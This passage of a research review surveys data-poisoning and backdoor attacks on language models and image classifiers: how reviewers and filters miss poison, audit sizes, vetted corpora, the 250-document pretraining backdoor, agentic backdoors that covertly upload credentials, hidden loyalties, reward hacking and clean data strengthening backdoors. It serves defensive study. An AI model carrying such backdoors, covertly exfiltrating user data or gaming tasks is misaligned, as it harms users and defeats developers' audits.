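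The human test used 16 sets of 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 10% of each set poisoned by a different attack. Three data-labelling companies supplied 48 reviewers, three for each set, who judged whether each picture was clean and matched its label.

| What the attacker changed | Example | Poison that reviewers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | An ordinary cat with the label "dog" | 8% |
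| Picture and label | A cat with a small patch added and the label "dog" | 11% |
| Picture only | A subtly altered dog with the label "dog" | More than 86% |

Reviewers noticed wrong labels easily. When the label was right, they did little better than random guessing, which would have missed about 90% of the poisoned pictures. They also flagged 9% of the clean pictures as poisoned. Zeng and colleagues caution that they used only one dataset, and its pictures are just 32 pixels wide, so people might do better with sharper images. But the gap between the attack types probably has a more general cause, which is that reviewers look for mistakes and a picture of a dog labelled "dog" contains none. The equivalent in text would be an accurate, well-written article that contains a trigger phrase.

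The programs did not make up for this weakness. Zeng and colleagues tested five outlier-detection methods against four common attacks, using each method to select the 100 most normal-looking pictures in every class. No selection from an attacked class was more than 94% clean, and many contained more poison than a random selection would. In one case all 100 selected pictures were poisoned, although poison made up only 10% of the class. That method compared each picture with a typical example of its class, reconstructed from a model trained on the poisoned data, and the poison had probably distorted that example.

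Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, starts from the observation that a model trained on clean data predicts poisoned data badly. It therefore looks for a way to divide the dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Formally, it chooses the part B of the dataset D that maximizes

the total loss of θ(B) on the examples outside B

where θ(B) is the model that results from training on B. The method assumes that poisoned examples are a minority, so B must contain at least half of D.

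Trying every possible division would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs in B. A small neural network sets the weight from the example's loss. Training alternates between a model that learns from the weighted examples and the small network, which adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the examples with low weight. Zeng and colleagues repeat this several times from different random starts. They also crop, rotate, flip and blur each picture at random before weighting it, since a clean picture should keep a high weight through such changes. They then average the weights and keep the pictures with the highest average weights in each class.

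In every test on CIFAR-10, covering twelve attacks, the 1,000 pictures that Meta-Sift selected contained no poison. The same was true of nine attacks on three subsets of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The selections became less pure when Zeng and colleagues made them larger. On a set of about 39,000 traffic signs, precision fell beyond around 4,000 pictures for an attack that changed only labels, and beyond around 2,000 for one that changed only pictures. Meta-Sift is therefore suited to finding a small vetted set, perhaps 5% of the data. It was weakest against the attacks that human reviewers also missed.

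The main tests also used a lot of poison, between 10% and 33% of the attacked class or 20% of the whole dataset. Web poison may be thousands of times rarer. The method relies on poison being hard to predict from clean data, and an attacker who knew this could try to write predictable poison. Fluent text containing a false claim may already be fairly easy to predict.

### How much reading an audit takes

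Rare poison is also hard to find by reading. Suppose that a candidate vetted set contains 100 million documents and that 250 of them are poisoned, the number that was enough for a backdoor in earlier experiments. The chance that a reviewer who reads n documents at random meets at least one of the 250 is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^n

For this to reach 95%, n has to be about 1.2 million. At a minute per document, that is 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person.

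The reviewer must then recognize the poisoned document. Error rates for small pictures may not carry over to text, but they illustrate how missed poison increases the reading required. A reviewer who missed 11% of poisoned documents would have to read about 1.3 million documents for a 95% chance of catching a poisoned one, and a reviewer who missed 86% would have to read about 8.6 million. A reviewer who flagged 9% of clean documents would raise about 110,000 false alarms while reading 1.2 million documents, which would contain three poisoned ones on average.

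Catching one poisoned document might lead the developer to others with the same source or wording, but it would not ensure that all the poison was removed. Reading everything would take one person more than 800 years, and a reviewer who missed 11% of the 250 poisoned documents would still leave about 27 in place.

A smaller set with the same number of poisoned documents takes less work to audit, but reviewers must read nearly the same fraction of it. With 250 poisoned documents, they must read about 1.2% of the set to have a 95% chance of coming across one, whether the set holds a million documents or 100 million. With only ten poisoned documents, they must read about 26%.

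An audit gives a more useful limit on the share of documents that are poisoned than on their number. If reviewers read 10,000 random documents and correctly find no poison, the developer can be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the set is poisoned. That may be low enough to ease concern about the model's average loss, but a set of 100 million documents could still contain almost 30,000 poisoned ones, over a hundred times as many as the backdoor needed.

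The same rarity makes a small vetted set easy to obtain. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a random selection of 1,000 has a 99.75% chance of containing no poisoned documents, even if nobody checks the selection. A random selection of ten million would contain about 25. A developer can therefore get a few thousand clean examples to calibrate a detector much more easily than a clean corpus for pretraining.

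This holds only for random selections. Attackers often target one subject, and a developer may choose vetted data by subject too. If all 250 poisoned documents concerned the same drug, and the developer collected 10,000 documents about that drug, the poisoned documents could make up to 2.5% of the collection.

### Documents that look harmless one at a time

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer who read every document could miss poison that consists of a pattern across documents. For example, in a set of a thousand restaurant reviews, the phrase "a rainy Tuesday" might appear only in favourable ones. No single review would be false or suspicious, but a model trained on them might learn to associate the phrase with praise. Genuine data also contains many such coincidences, and NIST explains that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something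 about the attack.

Cloud and colleagues reported a more extreme case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the experiment. The researchers instructed one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, giving answers such as "Purrfect!" and naming the cat as its favourite animal, although its training data contained no reference to cats.

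Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later showed it in another open model, Gemma-3-4B. A reviewer could read every sequence and find no reason to reject any of them. A filter for mentions of cats would remove nothing, because the sequences contain none.

The experiment differs from an attack through the web because the student's fine-tuning data came entirely from the teacher, whereas an outsider would control a tiny part of a pretraining corpus. Cloud and colleagues' result does not show that a few hundred number sequences among millions of ordinary documents would have any effect.

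The cause of the effect is also in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. If that is right, the risk should be much lower in pretraining, which adjusts all the parameters. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation is harder to check for OpenAI's models, in which the effect was most reliable.

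The risk is more immediate for fine-tuning sets that a language model has written. The developer has to vet the model as well as the text, but could easily regard such data as vetted because no stranger contributed to it and every example passes inspection. Rewriting suspect text with a model lets many slanted claims through, and it also makes that model a new author of everything it processes, so that model needs vetting too.

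## Training on vetted data alone

The simplest way to use a vetted set is to train only on it. The developer avoids any poison in the unchecked set but loses whatever else the model would have learned from it. Whether this tradeoff is reasonable depends on how much text a developer could vet and how good a model trained on that text could be.

### How much text comes from identified sources

The best evidence comes from corpora that researchers built to avoid copyright disputes, because this forced them to identify where each document came from. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes one that combines 30 English-language sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, wikis and computer code, all in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse. Filtering for language, quality, scanning errors and toxicity reduces the collection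 from 7.6 terabytes to 1.84, or roughly 460 billion tokens at about four bytes per token.

*Common Corpus*, by Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), is larger and multilingual. It holds 2 trillion tokens, 44% of them from old books and newspapers that libraries have digitised.

Both teams selected text for its licence, which does not show whether the text is poisoned. Kandpal and colleagues left out several sources for fear that they contained copyrighted work republished under a false licence. To find usable web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers, then checked the thousand domains with the most text by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. A poisoned page with a genuine open licence would pass all these checks. The licence also has no bearing on accuracy, and one of the corpus's news sources is Tasnim, a semi-official Iranian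 news agency.

Some text is openly licensed because strangers wrote it. StackExchange questions and answers, Wikipedia and other wikis, discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub and Ubuntu chat logs make up 11% of the filtered Common Pile but 30% of the mixture that Kandpal and colleagues trained on, because the team repeated these sources four to six times. Public code adds another 13%. Patents, which are much harder for a stranger to tamper with, fell from 36% of the text to 4% of the mixture. The team set these weights partly by training a small model on each large source and seeing how well it did, so some of the most useful text is also the easiest to poison. The corpus contains only the original version of each GitHub comment, so a later edit that corrects a comment would not reach the model.

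A developer who wanted a stricter set could keep only text from institutions that control what they publish. In *Common Corpus*, the government, cultural and scientific collections total about 1.57 trillion tokens. This estimate is generous because it assumes every journal and archive involved can be trusted. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the usual size of a training set between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. The stricter set would fall within that range, but it would be only 4% to 11% of the 14 to 36 trillion tokens that Langlais and colleagues report for DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, all recent open models when they wrote.

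Developers can also buy text from publishers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a project with a strong interest in doing so, but its commercially licensed corpus supplied only 1.3% of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining. Most of the rest came from open datasets, including large web collections released by NVIDIA. Richer companies could presumably buy more.

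### How the resulting models compare

Kandpal and colleagues used their corpus to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. They compared each with web-trained models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens, and so needed about the same computing power. The table shows some of the scores as percentages. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval tests programming, with ten attempts per problem.

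| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.8 | 58.8 |
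| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

On average, the Comma models do about as well as rivals trained with equal compute. They are better at academic knowledge and code and clearly worse at everyday situations. But the rivals date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become better at filtering web text. In a smaller but fairer test, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web corpus, scored higher than the one trained on their own corpus on HellaSwag (48.2% to 39.9%) and on PIQA, a test of practical reasoning about physical objects (73.4% to 65.8%). The two models were level on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions.

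Comparing models at equal compute favors vetted data, because the web's main advantage is that it has enough text for much longer training. Qwen3 8B is only slightly larger than the Comma models but was trained on 18 to 36 times as many tokens. It scores 14 points higher than Comma v0.1-2T. That gap is closer to what a developer would give up in practice by using only vetted data, although some of it must come from other improvements in training. Kandpal and colleagues caution that such different training budgets do not allow a reliable comparison.

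The models trained on *Common Corpus* are weaker evidence, because they are small and were not compared with models that had matched training. The larger one has 1.2 billion parameters. On XStoryCloze, where a model chooses between two endings to a story, it scored 52.6%, little better than guessing, while Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 59.4%. The larger *Common Corpus* model did match Gemma on a multilingual grammar test. Langlais and colleagues say that their corpus is only large enough for small models.

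*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025), a later corpus of 211 billion tokens, did better by relaxing the rules for what to include. Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters trained on it beat those trained on the Comma data or *Common Corpus* by a wide margin. They came close to models trained on good web corpora, though the two best web corpora still gave better results. But *MixtureVitae* contains a lot of web text. Its pipeline accepts pages from listed government and openly licensed sites, plus any others that contain a phrase such as "CC-BY-SA" and no restrictive terms like "all rights reserved". An attacker could therefore get a page without such terms accepted by typing "CC-BY-SA" at the bottom. The result is encouraging for developers worried about copyright, but it is only weak evidence about training on vetted data alone.

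### Repeating the text

A developer with too little vetted text can train on it several times. Kandpal and colleagues trained on many of their better sources six times to fill their one-trillion-token run. For the two-trillion-token run, they doubled the number of passes over every source, up to 16 for some.

The longer run raised the average score from 54.7 to 57.4 and MMLU from 42.4 to 49.8, but the score on the harder ARC questions fell from 52.8 to 45.8. The team had also changed the batch size and learning rate, so repetition may not explain all of these differences. They expected diminishing returns from so many passes and thought a mixture designed for two trillion tokens would have done better. Repeating good text can still be better than adding bad text, but it cannot close the gap to the largest web-trained models, because reaching 36 trillion tokens would take about 18 passes over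 all of *Common Corpus* or 78 over the filtered Common Pile.

Training on the same data repeatedly also repeats any poison that the vetting missed. In the longer Comma run, the model would have seen a poisoned StackExchange answer about 12 times. Twelve copies of one poisoned document may well affect a model less than 12 different ones, but a developer who counts poisoned documents should also count how many times the model trains on each.

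### Generating more text

The other way to make up for a small dataset is to add synthetic text, which a language model writes. Nguyen and colleagues used it heavily, mostly for mathematics, code and reasoning, where openly licensed human text is scarce. Their models were particularly strong in mathematics and code. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out because the legal status of text from a model trained on unlicensed data is unsettled.

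The generator has usually learned from the web, so it may itself be poisoned. Nguyen and colleagues required permissive licences for both the generator and its source material, but a permissively licensed generator can still be poisoned. A generator trained only on vetted text would avoid this problem, but it would have the limits of the Comma models and could teach a new model little of what the vetted text left out.

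Whether a poisoned generator passes on its poison probably depends on the type. A slanted claim is likely to spread, because the generator may repeat it whenever the subject comes up. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, poisoning 0.1% of training tokens raised the preference of the largest model tested for the attacker's favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. Synthetic text usually comes from fine-tuned models, so the slant it carries may be weak.

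A backdoor should spread less easily, since a developer has no reason to put the trigger in the generator's instructions. The trigger could still appear in web text that the generator rewrites. Graf and colleagues tested a related case in which GPT-4o-mini, a presumably clean model, paraphrased poisoned documents that paired a trigger with answers to dangerous requests. The dangerous content survived in 70% of documents and the trigger in only 6.7%. The rewriting would therefore have largely broken the backdoor but left most of the harmful examples in the data, where they might affect the trained model's behaviour in general.

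Synthetic text with no visible poison may still pass on traits of the model that generated it, an effect called subliminal learning. The risk may be much smaller when synthetic text is only part of a pretraining corpus.

Developers also find it hard to keep synthetic text out when they want to. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil-language model whose developers had a rule against training it on assistant replies written by leading commercial models. An audit found text from such models in two places in the training data. The late-pretraining data also included two public Tamil instruction sets that other people had made with commercial models. Even historical documents can pass through a web-trained model. Langlais and colleagues built a program on Meta's Llama 3 8B to correct scanning errors in old books and newspapers, and the program may in effect rewrite a passage where the scan is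 badly damaged.

### What vetted sources leave out

Recent events are the clearest gap. News makes up 0.04% of the Comma training mixture, even with the news text repeated six times, and data collection ended in late 2024. In *Common Corpus*, several collections from European libraries contain only titles published before 1884, because their copyright has certainly expired. This text predates language models, so it is very unlikely to have been poisoned. But a nineteenth-century medical manual can still give dangerous advice and will not mention antibiotics.

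A developer could let the model search the web for recent facts, but that would bring back the weakness behind DuckDuckGo's false report of President Trump's death.

Most languages have far less vetted text than English. The Common Pile is almost entirely English. *Common Corpus* has at least 10 billion tokens in only nine languages. One of these is Latin, with 36 billion tokens, which is 16 times as many as Chinese and nearly 80 times as many as Hindi. Dedicated projects can increase the supply for a language. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, combined 21 Dutch collections with 36 billion tokens that no other pretraining corpus contained. To reach a useful size, they still had to add about 487 billion tokens of English, German, Danish and code from existing datasets, some of it from Common Crawl.

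Languages with little web text may also need more protection because, as Graf and colleagues point out, an attacker can more easily fill a large share of that text. A developer working in such a language would have more reason to avoid unchecked data but less vetted data to use instead.

Coverage of specialised topics depends partly on how common open licences are in each field. They are common in medicine, and the largest set of research papers in the Common Pile includes 2.4 million on that subject, but only about 31,000 on law and 27,000 on art. The corpus also contains millions of court decisions, so it has plenty of legal text but little academic discussion of law. Personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport are also poorly represented, which Kandpal and colleagues suggest is one reason for the low HellaSwag scores. Curators sometimes remove subjects on purpose. Nguyen and colleagues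 dropped English Wikipedia articles about films, sporting events and living people, partly to stop models from memorising facts about individuals.

### The baseline for any mixture

Adding unchecked data to a vetted set is worth the risk only if the resulting model is better than one trained on the vetted set alone. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used this comparison in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* to judge an attack on image classifiers. They altered photographs almost invisibly, so that a picture of a dog contained features that a neural network associates with cats, and left the labels unchanged. A standard classifier trained only on such pictures from CIFAR-10 was right 6.25% of the time, below the 10% expected from guessing.

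They then assumed that the developer had some clean pictures and that all the others were poisoned. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Clean share of the data | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, all data | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30 | 85.34 | 45.18 | 47.81 |
| 20% | 87.90 | 88.23 | 53.48 | 54.24 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | 62.79 | 61.20 |
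| 80% | 93.90 | 93.65 | 64.65 | 63.95 |

When a tenth of the data was clean, adding the poisoned pictures improved accuracy by about three points, presumably because an altered picture of a dog still shows a dog. When half the data was clean, the poisoned pictures slightly reduced accuracy, so a developer with that much clean data would have done better to discard them. This was an extreme case. Most unchecked web text is not poisoned, so it would normally help much more.

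How much accuracy the classifier lost by training on a small clean set also depended on the task. When all its data was clean, it reached 94.56% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 66.56% on the thousand classes of ImageNet. With only a clean tenth of the data, it reached 87% of that full accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 68% on ImageNet. Language models have to learn much more than a thousand categories, so they could lose even more.

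For average performance, a mixture passes the test if

performance of the mixture under the worst attack allowed > performance of the vetted set alone

When the vetted set is small, a model trained on it alone is poor, so it is easy to do better by adding unchecked data. This becomes harder as the vetted set grows. Adding unchecked data cannot reduce the risk of a planted backdoor, because a model trained only on clean data has none. The developer therefore has to decide how much backdoor risk to accept in return for a more capable model.

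## Whether adding clean data dilutes poison

A developer who cannot find the poison in the unchecked set might try to dilute it by adding vetted text until the poisoning rate is too low to matter. This roughly works for protecting a model's general quality, where Halder and colleagues found that the damage falls as a power of the poisoning rate. Most of the evidence suggests that it does not work against backdoors.

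### The 250-document experiments

Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to supply more documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

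They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a computing budget. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They trained each of the eight combinations of model size and corpus size three times at each poison count, for a total of 72 models.

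A poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A backdoored model should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it in a model that had not yet been fine-tuned. They gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably damaged and the attack had worked.

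The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

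Model size may confound these results. Larger models learn more from each example, which may have offset a real dilution of the poison by the clean text. The runs with half and double the usual text help separate the two effects because they vary the clean data at a fixed model size. They also showed little difference, but they cover only a fourfold range. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since large models are usually trained on large corpora.

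### Poisoning rate, batches and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues ran experiments that needed less compute to find out what else affected the attack's success. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on data that included poisoned examples, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. At every rate, how often the attack succeeded depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far.

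The way the poison was spread across training had a smaller effect. Training software processes data in batches and adjusts the model's parameters once per batch. Souly and colleagues varied how often a batch contained poison and whether 10%, 25% or 50% of such a batch was poisoned. When poison made up more of each poisoned batch, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. They suggest, but did not test, that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data, and that concentrating the poison gives it fewer adjustments for the same number of examples. An attacker on the web cannot control how documents are batched, and a few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus would rarely share a batch.

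They also poisoned three copies of Pythia saved at different points in its original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. All three learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, so a model that had already read four times as much clean text was no more resistant. (Clean training *after* the poison is another matter, and it did weaken the backdoor.)

The fine-tuning experiments cover a much wider range of clean dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. When the backdoor was a switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the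 dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

To summarise the GPT-3.5-turbo results, Souly and colleagues searched for a simple formula that fitted them. With n examples in total, of which β are poisoned, they obtained

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

As β grows, the exponent 0.9^β shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. The β needed for a given success rate grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. The formula implies that an attacker who wants 80% success needs about a sixth more poisoned examples when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit equally well, so extrapolating from this one to a web-scale corpus would be unwise. The formula they fitted to the Pythia runs does not contain n.

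The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered more than the clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. The figure of 250 documents is therefore specific to their attack and training settings, and 100 documents may not be a safe number even though 100 failed in their tests.

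All of these backdoors are also simple. A fixed phrase makes the model produce gibberish, change language or stop refusing. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour requires more poison. They pretrained no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are far bigger.

### Replications and exceptions in 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples for a more complicated backdoor. They fine-tuned an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. Once the date in its instructions reached 2026, the agent was to do what the user asked and also upload the user's credentials without mentioning it. In their scenario the attacker is whoever trains and publishes the model, so the experiment does not show that a stranger could do this through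 the web. It does separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data, because the 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model varied the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Successful attacks became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The researchers found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by the share of poison. The threshold was not sharp, since four runs in one setting that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Those four runs ended with almost identical training loss. A developer therefore can't assume that a count just below such a threshold is safe, or rely on training loss to reveal a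 backdoor.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) also reports that the poisoned share of the training data made little difference. Models with a hidden loyalty showed it in between 55.5% and 64.5% of tests when that share ranged from 3.125% to 12.5%. Those shares are still thousands of times higher than those in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

The main exception is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They poisoned only the pretraining data, then fine-tuned each model on clean data to make it an agent, and tested whether a trigger made it download and run a script from the attacker's website. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt included the command. The table shows results for a trigger made of rare characters, with one run per row.

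| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
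| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With 250 documents the attack failed completely, and it also failed at all three sizes when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. This backdoor needs far more poison than the gibberish one. The table is weak evidence on whether count or rate matters, because the results vary so much by chance. For the largest model, the attack did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, and three repetitions of the last row gave results ranging from 3.8% to 20%.

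Hu and colleagues' results are also harder to compare with those of Souly and colleagues than the document counts suggest. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the earlier experiments, so their 2,500 documents contain roughly as much text as the original 250. They measured the backdoor after clean fine-tuning, which may have removed some of what the model had learned.

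Hu and colleagues' results suggest that larger models learn more from the same poison. In their main experiments, models of three sizes were each trained on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. With the file-path trigger, the attack success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. If this trend continues, a developer who trains a larger model on the same mixture will be more exposed, but nobody has tested this at the size of a commercial model.

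The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs depends on the trigger as well as the behaviour. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments on backdoors meant to activate only when several strings all appear together. With nine strings, some runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples, and with ten strings most failed. A very selective trigger may therefore require many more documents than a single phrase.

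Poison without a trigger behaves more as the dilution argument predicts. When Graf and colleagues planted comments favouring one company over its rival, the preference of their smallest model shifted by 18.6 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 3.0 points at 0.001%. Clean text about the companies can counter such a slant, but a hundredfold cut in the poisoning rate reduced the shift only about sixfold. The number of poisoned tokens also fell with the rate, so these results don't show how much of the reduction a developer would get by adding clean text and leaving the poison in place.

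### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

In the work described so far, clean data at worst failed to help. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor much stronger. The title refers to the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it more potent.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment is a variation on subliminal learning, the effect by which a model passed on an obsession with cats through number sequences. They instructed a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. These lists, which contained only numbers, were the poison. The clean examples were lists that the same model wrote for other users without the instruction about German. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on the lists and asked the copies everyday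 questions.

A copy of the model that trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. As Clarke and colleagues added clean lists, the share of German replies to users named Michael rose, reaching 72% with 100,000 clean lists. Replies to users with other names stayed in English. A copy that trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave no German replies, so the longer training did not cause the rise. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German replies.

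They found the same pattern in three experiments that do not involve subliminal learning.

| Experiment | Training data | What they measured | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German replies | 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean | Replies to Michael in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names | 600 poisoned, 20,000 clean | Replies to Michael in a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking | 970 examples in total, all or a fifth of them poisoned | Misaligned replies under the training prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
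| Digit classifier | 500 poisoned, 9,000 clean | Marked digits classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the poisoned examples of the bird experiment, Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an obsolete name from an 1838 book. In the clean examples, James or Alice got a still-current name from the same book. The trained model often replied to Michael as though it lived in the 19th century, even on subjects such as medicine or immigration. The 71.9% figure is probably too high, because another language model did the scoring. Clarke and colleagues hand-checked 220 of the scorer's positive verdicts, from runs with a different trained model, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%.

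Reward hacking means gaming the test for a task instead of doing the task well. The poisoned examples showed this behaviour under a prompt that asked for it, a technique called inoculation prompting. Developers hope the model will connect the bad behaviour with the prompt and behave well without it. In the clean examples, the model gave its own normal answers under a normal prompt. Clean examples replaced poisoned ones, so the training set stayed the same size. The model became more misaligned from 194 poisoned examples than from 970, but the extra misalignment appeared only under prompts like the one used in training. In one reply to a request for ways to make money quickly, the model recommended stealing from the elderly. The effect was the smallest of the four, at 15.7% against 4.3% for the untrained model.

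In the digit experiment, Clarke and colleagues put a white patch in the corner of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. With or without clean data in the training set, the classifier almost always labelled patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 extended the backdoor to other digits. The patch then also made the classifier label most examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, though those digits had never been poisoned.

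The clean data had to be of the same kind as the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, German replies fell to 0%. General instructions did not produce the 19th-century persona either. In the reward-hacking experiment, four unrelated datasets gave misalignment rates between 6.0% and 9.7%, compared with 6.7% for poison alone, so some of them may have had a slight effect. Mixing unrelated data with clean data of the right kind weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

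Clean data did dilute the poison when there was little of it. With 500 poisoned lists, German replies peaked at between 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 clean lists, and at 2% or less when there were 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, they peaked at between 42% and 62% even among 400,000 clean ones. Clarke and colleagues found that the backdoor faded once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. This is unlikely to be a general rule, because the backdoor worked in Souly and colleagues' largest model even though a batch would have needed about a billion tokens to contain one poisoned document on average. Their poisoned documents contained the gibberish itself, which is probably a much stronger training signal than a faint pattern in a list of numbers.

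Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which clean data weakened poison. In one study, a backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the human preference data was poisoned. In another, subliminal learning nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. Adding clean data can therefore weaken poison as well as strengthen it, and so far only fine-tuning experiments on small models have shown the strengthening effect. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which some researchers blame for subliminal learning. As evidence against that explanation, Clarke and colleagues also saw German replies after full fine-tuning of another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it. However, six of those nine runs later lost the behaviour. Nobody has yet tested whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

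The result means a developer cannot show that a suspicious batch of data is safe by training a model on it and looking for bad behaviour, because the 5,000 poisoned lists would have passed that test.

### Why contrast teaches the trigger

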